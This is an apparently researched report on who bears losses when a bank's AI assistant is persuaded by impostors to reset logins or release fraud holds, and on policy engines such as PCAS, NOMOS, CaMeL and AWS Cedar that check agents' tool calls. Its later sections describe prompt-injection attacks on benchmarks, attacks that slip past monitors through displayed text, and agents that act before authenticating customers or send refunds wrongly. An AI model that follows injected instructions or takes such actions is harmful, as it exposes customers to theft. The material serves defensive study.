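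Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that a bank may document who can invoke an agent, which systems it can reach and what it can do. The bank may also treat prompts, outputs and logs as data to govern. The summary presents these steps as optional, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. A prudent bank will probably still read the framework, because its examiner will have read it.

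State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have taken a similar approach. Their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions. The guidelines explicitly cover generative models and agents. Institutions would keep an inventory of their AI uses and judge how much each one matters, partly by how heavily they rely on it.

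FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, comes closest to describing a decision record. In its 2026 oversight report, it suggests that firms log prompts and outputs and track which model version they used and when. It also warns that an agent's multi-step reasoning can make an outcome hard to trace. A broker that followed these suggestions could show an investigator the model's prompts and outputs from March 3. The broker would still need the verified facts and the account system's log to show whether the person making the request was the customer.

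## Who bears the loss

Records can show that a bank's model let an impostor into an account, but they don't determine who pays for the loss. Suppose an impostor gives the model a false story, and the model resets a customer's login. The impostor logs in and sends $9,000 to an account at another bank. The customer never dealt with the impostor and notices the payment the next morning.

No court appears to have ruled on who bears a loss caused by a language model's authorization decision. A judge would have to apply rules that legislators wrote with stolen cards, forged orders and careless employees in mind. Those rules treat consumers and businesses differently and vary by country.

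### A US consumer

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it, protect consumers from unauthorized transfers. *Electronic Fund Transfers*, an article from the training firm Bankers Compliance, quotes the definition: a transfer that someone other than the consumer initiates "without actual authority" and that brings the consumer no benefit. The definition excludes transfers made by someone to whom the consumer gave the card or code, transfers in which the consumer took part in the fraud, and transfers initiated by the bank or its employee.

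The impostor's payment fits this definition. According to the *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, a payment is unauthorized if a third party made it with login details stolen in a data breach or obtained through "fraudulent inducement". Tricking the bank's own model into issuing new login details seems to fit that wording at least as well as tricking the customer does.

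If the impostor had asked the model to make the payment itself, the bank might argue that the exclusion applied because the bank had initiated the transfer. This would help the bank little, because under the official interpretation of Regulation E, consumers are not liable for erroneous or fraudulent transfers by a bank's employees. The regulation also requires banks to correct any incorrect transfer, though neither provision mentions software.

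The consumer may still owe something, depending on how quickly they report the loss. The CFPB describes three tiers of liability: up to $50, up to $500, and unlimited. Under the federal regulation, as published in the eCFR, the $50 limit applies if the consumer reports the loss or theft of a card, code or other means of access (an "access device") within two business days of learning about it.

The higher tiers add liability only for transfers that happened after a missed deadline and that an earlier report would have prevented. America's Credit Unions' *Back to Basics* gives the last deadline as 60 days after the institution sends the statement showing the first unauthorized transfer. A customer who lost $9,000 in one payment would owe at most $50, even if they reported it several weeks late. If the impostor instead sent $3,000 first and the other $6,000 more than 60 days after that statement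 went out, a customer who had still not reported the first payment could lose the $6,000.

The bank may not be able to charge the customer even the $50. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, a bank can't charge the consumer anything unless it gave them certain disclosures and, where the thief used an access device, the consumer had "accepted" that device. Under the CFPB text of the regulation, a consumer accepts a device by requesting and receiving it, by signing it or by using it. The customer did none of these things with the password that the model gave the impostor. A bank could argue that the new password is only one part of a means of access the customer accepted years ago, and no ruling appears to settle whether that argument holds when a model resets the password.

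The bank also can't make customers bear more of the loss because they were careless. The CFPB's interpretation gives the example of a customer who writes their PIN on their debit card, which does not increase their liability. Having their date of birth on social media doesn't increase it either.

Once the customer reports the payment, the bank has ten business days to investigate, or generally 45 calendar days if it provisionally returns the money. It must correct an error within one business day of finding it. If it rejects the claim, it must explain why in writing and tell the customer they can ask for the documents it relied on, as Temenos' *Don’t Get Bit by the 60-Day Rule* describes. It can then take back the provisional credit, but for five business days after notifying the customer it must honor certain payments from the account without overdraft fees, according to Consumer Compliance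 Outlook's *Error Resolution Procedures and Consumer Liability Limits for Unauthorized Electronic Fund Transfers*.

The Act puts the burden on the bank to prove that a transfer was authorized. A model's note reading "identity confirmed" would carry little weight, and the right to documents may let the customer's lawyer see the decision record or learn that there isn't one. A court can triple the damages if the bank knowingly rejected a claim without a reasonable basis.

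The payment method can change who bears the loss, because Regulation E excludes wire transfers. In January 2025 Paul Oetken, a federal judge in Manhattan, let New York's attorney general pursue a claim that the Electronic Fund Transfer Act nevertheless covers the customer's side of a wire ordered online. The suit accuses Citibank of refusing to refund people whose accounts thieves had broken into. Citibank appealed. If it wins, a consumer who lost $9,000 by wire would have to rely on the weaker rules for businesses.

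### A US business

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has enacted, covers payments by businesses. The bank must refund an unauthorized payment with interest unless it can shift the loss to the customer. Under Massachusetts's *Section 4A-202*, a payment order counts as the customer's, "whether or not authorized", if the bank and the customer agreed on a "commercially reasonable" security procedure. Minnesota's *336.4A-202 Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* also requires the bank to prove that it acted in good faith and met its own obligations.

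A chat assistant that resets logins may not be part of the security procedure. Article 4A defines a security procedure as one that the bank and the customer have agreed on for verifying payment orders or detecting errors in them, and few businesses will have agreed to a reset by chat. The bank would instead cite the password and the one-time code, which the impostor entered correctly. The business would answer that these don't protect the account if an impostor can get the login reset.

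US courts have looked at the whole process before. In *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012), thieves took about $589,000 from a construction company. The bank's software had rated the payments as unusually risky, but nobody at the bank acted on the scores. The bank also asked its security questions on nearly every payment, which gave malicious software more chances to record the answers. The appeals court held that these failures together made the procedure commercially unreasonable. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), another appeals court ruled for the bank, whose customer had lost $440,000 after declining in writing to require two employees to approve each payment.

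A judge decides, as a question of law, whether it is commercially reasonable to use a model that an impostor can persuade to approve a payment. The judge considers the customer's size and usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered and what similar banks do. Under the official comments, a procedure need not be the best available. A bank could fairly argue that impostors have always persuaded human staff too, and it might produce tests showing that they succeed less often against its model.

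The bank's argument probably fails if the model's judgment alone is enough for a reset. Requiring a code sent to the number on file is inexpensive and common, and federal guidance from 2021 already tells banks to guard against impostors who contact call centers and help desks. Under amendments to Article 4A that the drafters approved in 2022, requiring an order to come from a known email address or telephone number is not, by itself, a security procedure. A plausible story is weaker evidence than a known number. The bank is in a much better position if the model only proposes the reset and a rule requires a verified fact before it happens.

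Even if the procedure was reasonable, the bank still bears the loss under section 4A-203 if the business proves that the order did not come from anyone it had trusted with its payments, anyone who got into its payment systems, or anyone who obtained, from a source the business controlled, information that helped breach the procedure. Businesses often can't prove this because thieves commonly steal the password from the company's own computer, but in this case the thief got it from the bank's model.

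But the impostor may have persuaded the model with invoice details from the business's hacked mailbox. The bank would then argue that those details came from a source the customer controlled, and under this section it doesn't matter whether the customer was at fault. The claims field of the decision record, which shows what the impostor told the model, could determine who loses the $9,000.

### The UK

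UK law requires a bank to refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, the customer can lose up to £35 if their card or credentials are stolen, and the full amount if the bank proves that they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

The £35 charge doesn't apply if the customer could not have detected the theft before the payment, which was the case here. It also doesn't apply if an employee, agent or branch of the bank caused the loss. In law, an agent is normally a person or company rather than a model that engineers call an agent, so a customer would do better to rely on the first exception.

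Separate rules cover payments that a fraudster tricks the customer into making. Since October 7, 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator has required banks to reimburse consumers, very small businesses and charities for such payments made through Faster Payments, the UK's main instant transfer system. The Bank of England applies matching rules to CHAPS, which handles large transfers. The limit is £85,000 per claim. The sending bank normally reimburses the customer within five business days and recovers half from the receiving bank. The sending bank can deduct up to £100 from the reimbursement, unless the customer's vulnerability contributed to the loss.

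Customers have 13 months to claim. The rules exclude payments abroad and customers who were grossly negligent, a standard the regulator deliberately set high. In the UK, it therefore makes little difference whether the customer or the impostor sent the money if the amount is $9,000, but it could make a difference of £115,000 if the amount is £200,000.

### The EU now and under the new regulation

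Current EU law also requires a refund by the end of the next business day. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026), a press release on a judgment of October 15, describes a Polish customer who typed bank login details into a fake website and lost about €700. The bank refused a refund because it considered the customer grossly negligent. The Court ruled that the bank had to pay first and could then try to recover the money by proving gross negligence. The bank could delay the refund only if it had reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reported those grounds to the authorities.

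The new Payment Services Regulation would partly undo that ruling, to the customer's disadvantage. The April compromise text from the Council of the European Union lets a bank withhold the refund for up to 15 business days if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect gross negligence and gives them to the customer in writing.

In other ways, the text would help a customer whose password a model reset for an impostor. A payment that a third party makes with fraudulently obtained credentials would count as unauthorized. Proof that the impostor passed strong authentication would not necessarily show that the customer had approved the payment. If the bank failed to apply strong authentication where the regulation requires it, which includes online password changes, the customer would bear no loss unless they had acted fraudulently. If a model reset a password because of a persuasive story,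 without strong authentication, the bank therefore could not avoid the loss by showing that the customer had been grossly negligent.

The text would also delay a common next step in an account takeover, which is activating the bank's app remotely on a new phone. By default, the activation would take effect after four hours, and the bank would have to notify the customer through different channels. Customers could opt out of the delay in advance.

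The full Parliament still has to vote on the regulation, but the chair of the responsible committee said in May that she would recommend accepting the Council's text without amendment, according to Berryman. The current rules and the Polish ruling apply until at least late 2028.

### If the customer sent the money

In a version of this case with one fact changed, a scammer posing as the bank's security team tells the customer to move $9,000 to a "safe" account. The bank's fraud system holds the payment. The customer says in the chat, as the scammer instructed, that the money is for a builder, and the model releases the hold.

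| Customer | The impostor sends the money | The customer sends it after the model releases the hold |
|---|---|---|
| US consumer | Bank, except perhaps $50 | Customer, under Regulation E |
| US business | Bank, unless it proves a reasonable procedure and the business can't use section 4A-203 | Customer, under Article 4A |
| UK consumer | Bank | The two banks, half each, up to £85,000 |
| EU consumer, current law | Bank | Usually the customer |
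| EU consumer, new regulation | Bank | Bank, if the scammer misused its channels or it had good reason to suspect fraud and did not act |

Bankers Compliance's *Regulation E* gives the usual reading of US law, which is that a customer who pressed "send" authorized the payment, even if someone tricked them into it. A consumer who gives a scammer their password therefore has more protection than one who sends the money themselves on the scammer's instructions. A hold on the payment makes no difference, because Regulation E depends on who initiated the transfer, not on whether the bank noticed something wrong. A business is in the same position, since Article 4A's test of the security procedure matters only when the customer did not authorize the order.

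In the UK, the release of the hold could help the customer. A bank alleging gross negligence will usually want to show that the customer ignored a specific warning, which is harder if the bank's own assistant then released the payment. Since October 2024, UK banks have also been allowed to delay a payment for up to four business days when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

If the money went abroad, the reimbursement rules wouldn't apply. The customer would then face an unfavourable precedent in *Philipp v Barclays* (2023), in which a couple had moved £700,000 to the United Arab Emirates on a fraudster's instructions. The UK Supreme Court held that a bank's basic duty is to carry out its customer's clear orders, but it left open a claim that the bank had been too slow to try to recover the money.

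The reimbursement rule in Article 59 of the EU's new Payment Services Regulation covers consumers tricked by a fraudster posing as their own bank through channels attributed to that bank, such as its phone number. The consumer has to notify the bank promptly and report the fraud to the police. Someone who paid a fraudster posing as a relative or investment adviser would get nothing under this article. Morrison Foerster's *PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation* describes the new rules more broadly, as requiring full reimbursement when fraudsters trick customers into paying.

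Article 65 could help those people, and it fits the released hold more closely. A bank with objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud would have to suspend the payment, and if it did not, the customer would bear no loss unless they had acted fraudulently. This bank did suspend the payment, and the text lets a bank carry out a suspended payment after contacting the customer and reassessing its suspicion. The dispute would therefore be about whether the bank still had those reasons when it released the payment.

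The bank would have to prove that they had. If it had held the payment because the recipient's account was new and had received money from several other apparent victims, what the customer typed about a builder did not change those facts. If it had held the payment only because the amount was unusual, the customer's case would be weaker, since under the text an unusual payment does not by itself justify a suspicion of fraud. No court has interpreted this article, and a lot of money may depend on how much weight a bank can give a conversation.

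### Statements a bot makes for a company

A customer outside these refund rules could sue over the model's output. The best-known precedent is a small case against Air Canada. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It answered that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. But the chatbot also linked to a page with Air Canada's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel.

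In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada had suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that a customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was more accurate than another.

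The decision does not bind other courts, even in British Columbia. It also does not specify what kind of software produced the answer, though in November 2022 the software was probably not a modern language model. Still, the decision's reasoning is easy to apply elsewhere. Most US states have adopted a statute that lets a company's automated system form a contract even if no employee reviews its actions.

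Whether the customer can recover the $9,000 depends partly on whether they relied on a statement from the model. If the model resets a login for an impostor, the true customer has received no statement from it and so has no misrepresentation claim. If the model releases a hold and sends the customer a message that the payment looks safe, the customer has a claim close to Moffatt's. They would have to show that the bank was careless and that it was reasonable to believe the message. The bank would point to the customer's lies in the chat, and some US states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses.

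Later rulings have differed. In September 2025 a Hamburg court ordered xAI to stop spreading a false statement that Grok had posted about the German campaign group Campact, treating the post as the company's own. But in a case reported in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China rejected a claim against the developer of a general-purpose chatbot. The chatbot had given wrong information about a university and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. The court held that the software could not make a legally binding promise and that the developer had not adopted the chatbot's promise.

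The Chinese case is easy to distinguish from one involving a bank's assistant, because the developer had not put its chatbot in charge of university admissions, whereas a bank gives its assistant the job of handling its customers' payments. None of these rulings concerns a model that released money or granted access, so it remains unclear how far a bank is liable for such a decision outside the payment statutes.

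### What the bank can recover from its vendor

After refunding a customer, a bank may want its model's supplier to share the cost, but the bank can usually recover little under its contract. Suppliers of business software commonly limit their liability to about a year's fees and exclude lost profits. If impostors obtained 500 resets and each led to a $9,000 loss, the bank would lose $4.5 million. With annual fees of $400,000 and liability limited to one year's fees, it could recover less than 9% of that loss, and only after proving that the supplier had broken a promise. The bank may be unable to prove this if the supplier never promised that its model would resist persuasion.

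The bank probably has a better claim against a firm it hired to run the whole help desk than against one that only supplied a model, because the help desk firm agreed to follow a procedure. Clorox's suit against Cognizant will test such a claim, though that case involves human agents.

European statutes add little. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, but people can claim under it only for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for stolen money, and banks can't claim at all. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on liability for AI.

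The new payments regulation would make technical suppliers liable when they fail to provide services that strong authentication requires. Their liability would be proportional to the failure and capped at the amount of the payment. The rule would cover a vendor whose system checked the one-time codes, but probably not a company that supplied only the language model, because the bank chose to let the model's answer replace the check.

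AI suppliers may come under supervision before they become liable for losses. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) reports that European regulators have signaled that the Digital Operational Resilience Act, the EU's law on financial firms' technology risks, could extend to specialist AI companies. Oversight might make a supplier more careful, but it would not compensate anyone for a particular loss.

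In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a job applicant sue Workday, a vendor whose software screens candidates for employers. The judge accepted, at that early stage, that Workday could be the employers' agent under discrimination law because they had delegated the task of rejecting applicants to it. If a bank delegates refusals to a vendor's model, a wrongly refused customer could make a similar argument against the vendor, though no court has yet applied it to fraud checks.

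### Customers the bank refused by mistake

A refused customer often has no theft to report and no obvious sum to claim. In the EU, the main protection is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the customer can still demand human review, give their side and contest the decision.

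A request for a one-time code is probably too minor to count as a significant effect, but freezing someone's only account just before rent is due probably does. The Court of Justice has not ruled on either.

Since the Court's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, it is risky for a bank to rely on an employee clicking "confirm" to avoid Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a person whose loan application a lender then refused. The agency argued that only the lender had made a decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, if a language model summarizes fraud alerts and analysts follow its recommendation almost every time, the recommendation could itself count as the decision.

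An Amsterdam appeals court had reached a similar result in April 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their review little more than symbolic. A bank could avoid that finding by giving its reviewers evidence the model did not write and measuring how often they disagree with the model.

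The customer can also ask for an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that giving her an algorithm would not be enough. It suggested that a company might explain how different data would have changed the result. A bank can produce this kind of explanation for a language model's decision if it can rerun the decision with one statement removed from the input, but the model's own stated reason would be a poor substitute.

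The EU AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which brings duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, but it makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of significant decisions that rely on most of the listed high-risk systems. Someone refused a loan by a model can use this right, but someone whose salary has been frozen by a fraud model can rely only on the GDPR.

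An assistant that refuses an account reset probably doesn't need the exception, because account recovery isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A bank that reused its fraud model's output to turn down loans would have a weaker claim to the exception, since the model would then be assessing creditworthiness. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

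The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows more automated decisions. It replaces the general restriction in Article 22 of the UK GDPR with permission subject to safeguards, but keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Customers can still ask for human review.

Customers may get their most practical rights from the EU's new payments regulation. A bank that refused a payment would have to give specific reasons, unless another law prohibited it, and would have to give them within ten seconds for an instant transfer. It could not charge a fee for refusing a payment it suspected was fraudulent. After blocking a card or other means of payment, it would have two business days to check whether the block was still justified. Customers who wanted the block removed would have to be offered free help from a human, at least during business hours. They would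 not need to show that a machine had made the decision or that the decision had significant effects.

US consumers have a narrower remedy under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which makes a bank liable for damage caused by failing to carry out a properly ordered transfer, but only within the terms of the account. Those terms generally let the bank hold payments it considers suspicious. If a model misclassified a customer's honest explanation and the resulting hold cost them a house deposit, the customer would have to show that the hold went beyond what the contract allowed.

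## Moving the decision into a policy engine

In several of these disputes, a bank is better off if its model only proposes a reset and a rule requires a verified fact before the reset happens. This requires a policy engine, rules for it to evaluate, and code that sends every tool call through it. PCAS, the Policy Compiler for Agentic Systems, is a research system that supplies the engine and the code, while its users supply the rules. Its developers released it in February 2026 and had renamed it FORGE by October. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes the FORGE version.

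### A monitor in front of every tool call

PCAS is a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt to use a protected resource. It wraps the functions that an agent's software uses to run tools and send web requests. The model plans and writes as before, but when it proposes a tool call, the wrapper pauses the call until the policy engine allows or denies it. If the engine denies the call, the call doesn't run, and the model receives an explanation, for example that it must look up a booking before cancelling it. The model can then try again.

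The engine's rules are written in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. For example, one of the airline rules derives a denial if a call would book a flight with two checked bags and the customer has not asked for bags. The rules are deterministic, and a denial overrides any permission. With 32 agents running at once, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds at the monitor.

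Like any check outside the model, PCAS can stop a forbidden action only if every relevant call passes through it. Palumbo and colleagues add that the monitor must also receive accurate facts.

### What 48% and 93% measure

The February version of *Compiled Policy Enforcement* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that PCAS raised compliance with customer service policies from 48% to 93% across three leading models, with zero violations. If no monitored run broke a rule, one would expect compliance of 100% rather than 93%.

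The 93% most likely counts only runs in which the agent also completed the task. It is 1.94 times the starting figure, within the range of 1.68 to 2.93 that Vaughan gives for the improvement in pass rates. An agent can book the wrong flight, or give up after a refusal, without doing anything forbidden. The October paper calls such mistakes reasoning errors and counts them separately from violations. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, agents did nothing forbidden in 91.2% of 2,640 trials that included a prohibition, and most of their failures on those tasks came from incomplete work rather than violations.

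If every call passes through a working monitor, no agent can break the coded rules. A result of zero violations therefore confirms only that the software works, not that the rules match the airline's written policy.

The October paper drops the 48% and 93% figures. It tests three models on all 164 airline and retail tasks in τ²-bench, with four runs per task. The agents had the written policy in their instructions whether or not the monitor was used. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), which describes a similar system, cites different figures for PCAS, an increase from 58% to 98% on six selected tasks.

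| | Airline, no monitor | Airline, monitor | Retail, no monitor | Retail, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed in a single run | 74.7% | 81.5% | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Completed four times in a row | 58.0% | 67.3% | 71.9% | 74.6% |
| Mean cost per run | $0.257 | $0.266 | $0.256 | $0.261 |
| Mean time per run | 67.1 s | 70.7 s | 63.8 s | 63.6 s |

The gains are much smaller than in February, probably because most tasks don't lead the agent toward breaking a rule. In airline tasks where the monitor blocked at least one call, the success rate rose from 38.6% to 69.7%. In the other airline tasks, it stayed at 84.8%. The effect also varied by model. GPT-5.2 improved by 14.5 points on the airline tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell by 1.5.

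The blocked calls included 18 attempts to act for retail customers before authenticating them and 24 attempts to send refunds to the wrong place. These were mostly the agents' own mistakes, which a bank would want to prevent even if nobody were trying to defraud it.

### Following information back to its source

PCAS also records where information came from by storing each message, tool call and result as an event linked to the earlier events that could have influenced it. Suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant about recent transactions, the assistant reads a stranger's payment reference, and the model then proposes a payment. The monitor follows the links back from the proposed payment and finds the reference among its possible causes. Even if nobody has recognized the reference as an attack, a rule can deny the payment unless the recipient appears in the customer's request or on an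 approved list.

The links deliberately err on the side of caution by treating a model's message as dependent on everything in its context, whether or not the model used it. Strict rules can therefore block a lot of legitimate work. Palumbo and colleagues measured this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain hidden instructions meant to divert an agent. With only repeated reminders of the user's request, the agent completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks, and 14.1% of attacks succeeded. Forbidding any consequential action once the agent had read untrusted text cut successful attacks to 0.6%, but completed tasks fell to 33.2%. Under a finer policy, which checked the origin of each recipient or other target, 0.9% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 62.5% of tasks, about a quarter fewer than with reminders alone.

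Google DeepMind's CaMeL, an earlier design from 2025, separates trusted instructions from untrusted data inside the agent. One model receives the user's request and writes a plan. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from untrusted text. Ordinary software carries out the plan and tracks where each value came from. An instruction hidden in the untrusted text can corrupt a value but cannot add a step to the plan. Yu and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks in its main configuration, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that the drop ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points depending on the model.

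Several later designs keep the agent's structure unchanged and check its calls, as PCAS does. Progent has a model write a set of permissions for each user request. NOMOS instead turns a company's written policy into fixed rules in advance. Yu and colleagues compared the two on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with the same small open model serving as the agent in both tests.

| | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
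|---|---|---|
| No defense | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% |

Twelve of the 16 attacks that got past Progent involved two requests to pay a bill. Neither request named the recipient's account, so permissions based on the request could not restrict where the money went. NOMOS had a standing rule on recipients, but it also refused the genuine payment in one of these tasks because the supplier's account number appeared only in the bill. The difference in completed tasks could be chance, since there were only 16 tasks. The comparison also comes from NOMOS's developers.

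These defenses trust the user, which is reasonable when the attacker is a third party. But in an account takeover, the attacker is the one typing. A rule that checked only an address's origin would accept one that the Instagram attackers entered in the chat, because it would count as coming from the user. Account recovery needs rules that verify the requester's identity.

### A rule for changing an email address

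A short rule for the request "change my email" might look like this:

```
Request: change the email on ACCOUNT to NEW_ADDRESS

if NEW_ADDRESS was verified on ACCOUNT before this request:
    allow
else if a second factor has passed for this request
        and 3 days have gone by since it passed:
    allow
else:
    do not change the email
```

The model supplies only the account and the requested new address. The verified addresses, the result of the second factor and the time all come from systems that neither the model nor the requester can write to. When the second factor passes, the account system sends a notice to every contact address already on file, with an option to cancel and delete the request. Without that notice, the waiting period would delay a thief but wouldn't alert the owner.

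Suppose an honest customer has left a job and lost access to the work email address on the account, but still has the authenticator app that provides the second factor. They ask for the change on Monday morning and enter a code at 10:02.

| Input | Instagram attacker | Customer, Monday | Customer, Thursday at 10:02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address verified before the request | No | No | No |
| Second factor passed | No, the account has none | Yes | Yes |
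| Three days gone by | No | No | Yes |
| Decision | Not changed | Not changed yet | Changed |

The attacker's VPN and polite wording don't affect the decision because the rule doesn't take them as inputs. The code sent to the attacker's mailbox doesn't help either, because the first condition requires the address to have been verified beforehand. Without that requirement, the attacker could satisfy the condition if the software marked an address as verified as soon as someone returned a code from it.

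The customer waits three days for a change that a more permissive assistant could have made in seconds. If they had verified a backup address earlier, the change would have gone through immediately. An account owner with no backup address and no second factor gets the same answer as the attacker and has to use another recovery method, if there is one.

This rule covers only address changes. Sending a reset link is a separate action and needs its own rule, which should include the check that Meta says was missing. Without that rule, an attacker could request a link to the new address directly.

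### Amazon's gateway and Microsoft's toolkit

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a policy engine for agents, which became generally available in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools intercepts each call and checks it against the customer's rules. Once a customer attaches a policy, the gateway blocks any call that no rule permits, according to AWS.

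The rules are in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed. As in PCAS, a rule that forbids an action overrides one that permits it, and the order of the rules doesn't matter. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a rule that lets only a user named John use a refund tool, and only for refunds of "$500 or less". The sample code tests for amounts under $500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. The mistake is harmless in this example, but it shows how easily a coded rule can differ from the written policy.

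Cedar rules are fast and safe to run because they cannot make network calls or read files, but this also prevents them from looking up whether an address was verified last year. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a repost of an AWS article, describes one way to supply such facts. The developer's code, called an interceptor, runs before the Cedar check and adds information to the request. For the email rule, it could fetch the list of verified addresses and the time the second factor passed. An error in that code would give Cedar false information, just as a false claim from the model would.

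*ADR 0004* (2026), an architecture decision record for Microsoft's agent governance toolkit, describes a design that keeps language models out of the decision to allow or deny an action. The toolkit evaluates policies with declarative rules, including rules in Cedar. Microsoft chose this design mainly because guards based on language models add tens to hundreds of milliseconds to each action and give varying answers, whereas a control system has to be testable and fail safely. Microsoft accepts that any judgment about open-ended text then has to happen elsewhere, such as when people draft the rules or review what trial rules would have blocked.

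AWS lets policy rules use a score from its content filter, Guardrails. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes rules that compare this score with a fixed threshold, but the score depends on text that the requester may have written. PCAS similarly lets a rule use a language model's output. In one case study, a model checked whether a reply revealed private reasons for someone's absence, and Palumbo and colleagues describe this kind of check as inherently probabilistic. A bank can let such a score increase the proof required but not reduce it, as with what customers say in a chat.

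### Actions and replies that escape the check

A policy engine can block only the calls that pass through it. AWS's gateway covers only tool traffic that developers route through it, and PCAS covers only the functions its developers have wrapped. If an agent also has a database password and can open its own connection, a rule on email changes will not protect the email field.

Text shown to the customer can also bypass the policy engine. In the travel part of AgentDojo, some attacks succeeded against PCAS because their goal was to make the agent recommend a particular hotel, which required no tool call. The attack on bunq worked the same way, since the assistant only had to display a false identity check. Preventing such attacks requires controls on what the model reads and what the app displays.

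In other cases the call reaches the engine, but nobody has written the relevant rule. Yu and colleagues used a separate set of handwritten rules to check what NOMOS had missed on τ²-bench. The share of account-changing calls that broke these rules fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. Just over half of the shop's 40 remaining violations involved two requirements that NOMOS had never turned into rules. One of them restricted where refunds could go, and a similar gap at a bank could let money go to a thief.

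Oracle describes a prototype that limits the damage from a missing rule by applying two independent checks. The first tests whether the action matches the task the user gave the agent, and the second tests whether company policy permits it. An agent asked to show a sales report could not delete the file, even if the user had permission to delete it and no policy forbade it. The first check helps when an agent strays from its task, but it would not stop an impostor who asks for a reset, because the reset would match the task.

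### Inputs from the model or the requester

A rule can safely use some values from the model. AWS's sample rule reads the refund amount from the model's tool call, which is safe because the tool will pay that same amount. An "identity verified" field isn't safe to use this way, because the model can enter "true" for a customer whose identity hasn't been verified. A developer can sort the inputs by checking whether the tool also acts on the value or only the policy engine uses it.

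NOMOS accepts only tool results and the user's own messages as facts, never the model's claims. Yu and colleagues tested this with hidden instructions claiming that the account holder had already approved a payment, and none of those attacks succeeded. But the user's messages are reliable evidence only if the user is the account holder, because an impostor's "yes, go ahead" would also satisfy a rule that requires confirmation.

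Some of the PCAS airline rules depend on what customers say. One looks for a stated reason for cancelling, and in one of the test scenarios the customer relabels an accidental booking as a change of plans. The rules also check booking records, such as the cabin class and when the booking was made, which the customer can't change by rewording the request. If a rule relied on the stated reason alone, the customer could choose the outcome even though the rule was deterministic.

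### Rules that a model drafts wrongly

Written policies can run to hundreds of lines, so developers would like a model to translate them into enforceable rules. In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues compiled policy documents into code that runs before each action, and AWS lets customers describe Cedar rules in ordinary language. In NOMOS, a model drafted 79 candidate rules for the airline and 53 for the shop, with many duplicates. Automatic checks found that 29 of the airline rules and 7 of the shop rules could not work as written.

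One model-drafted policy turned the instruction "authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation" into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication was complete. This included the two lookup tools that perform authentication, so no user could have authenticated. A bank that made the same mistake with account recovery would lock out every customer who needed it. Larger models make such errors too. One produced a rule that would have blocked all 14 airline tools until the user had authenticated, in a system with no authentication tool.

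Structural checks don't reveal whether a rule means the right thing. For a phone company, NOMOS turned an instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment into a ban on requesting payment for overdue bills. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rule on past conversations. It would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in runs that had ended successfully.

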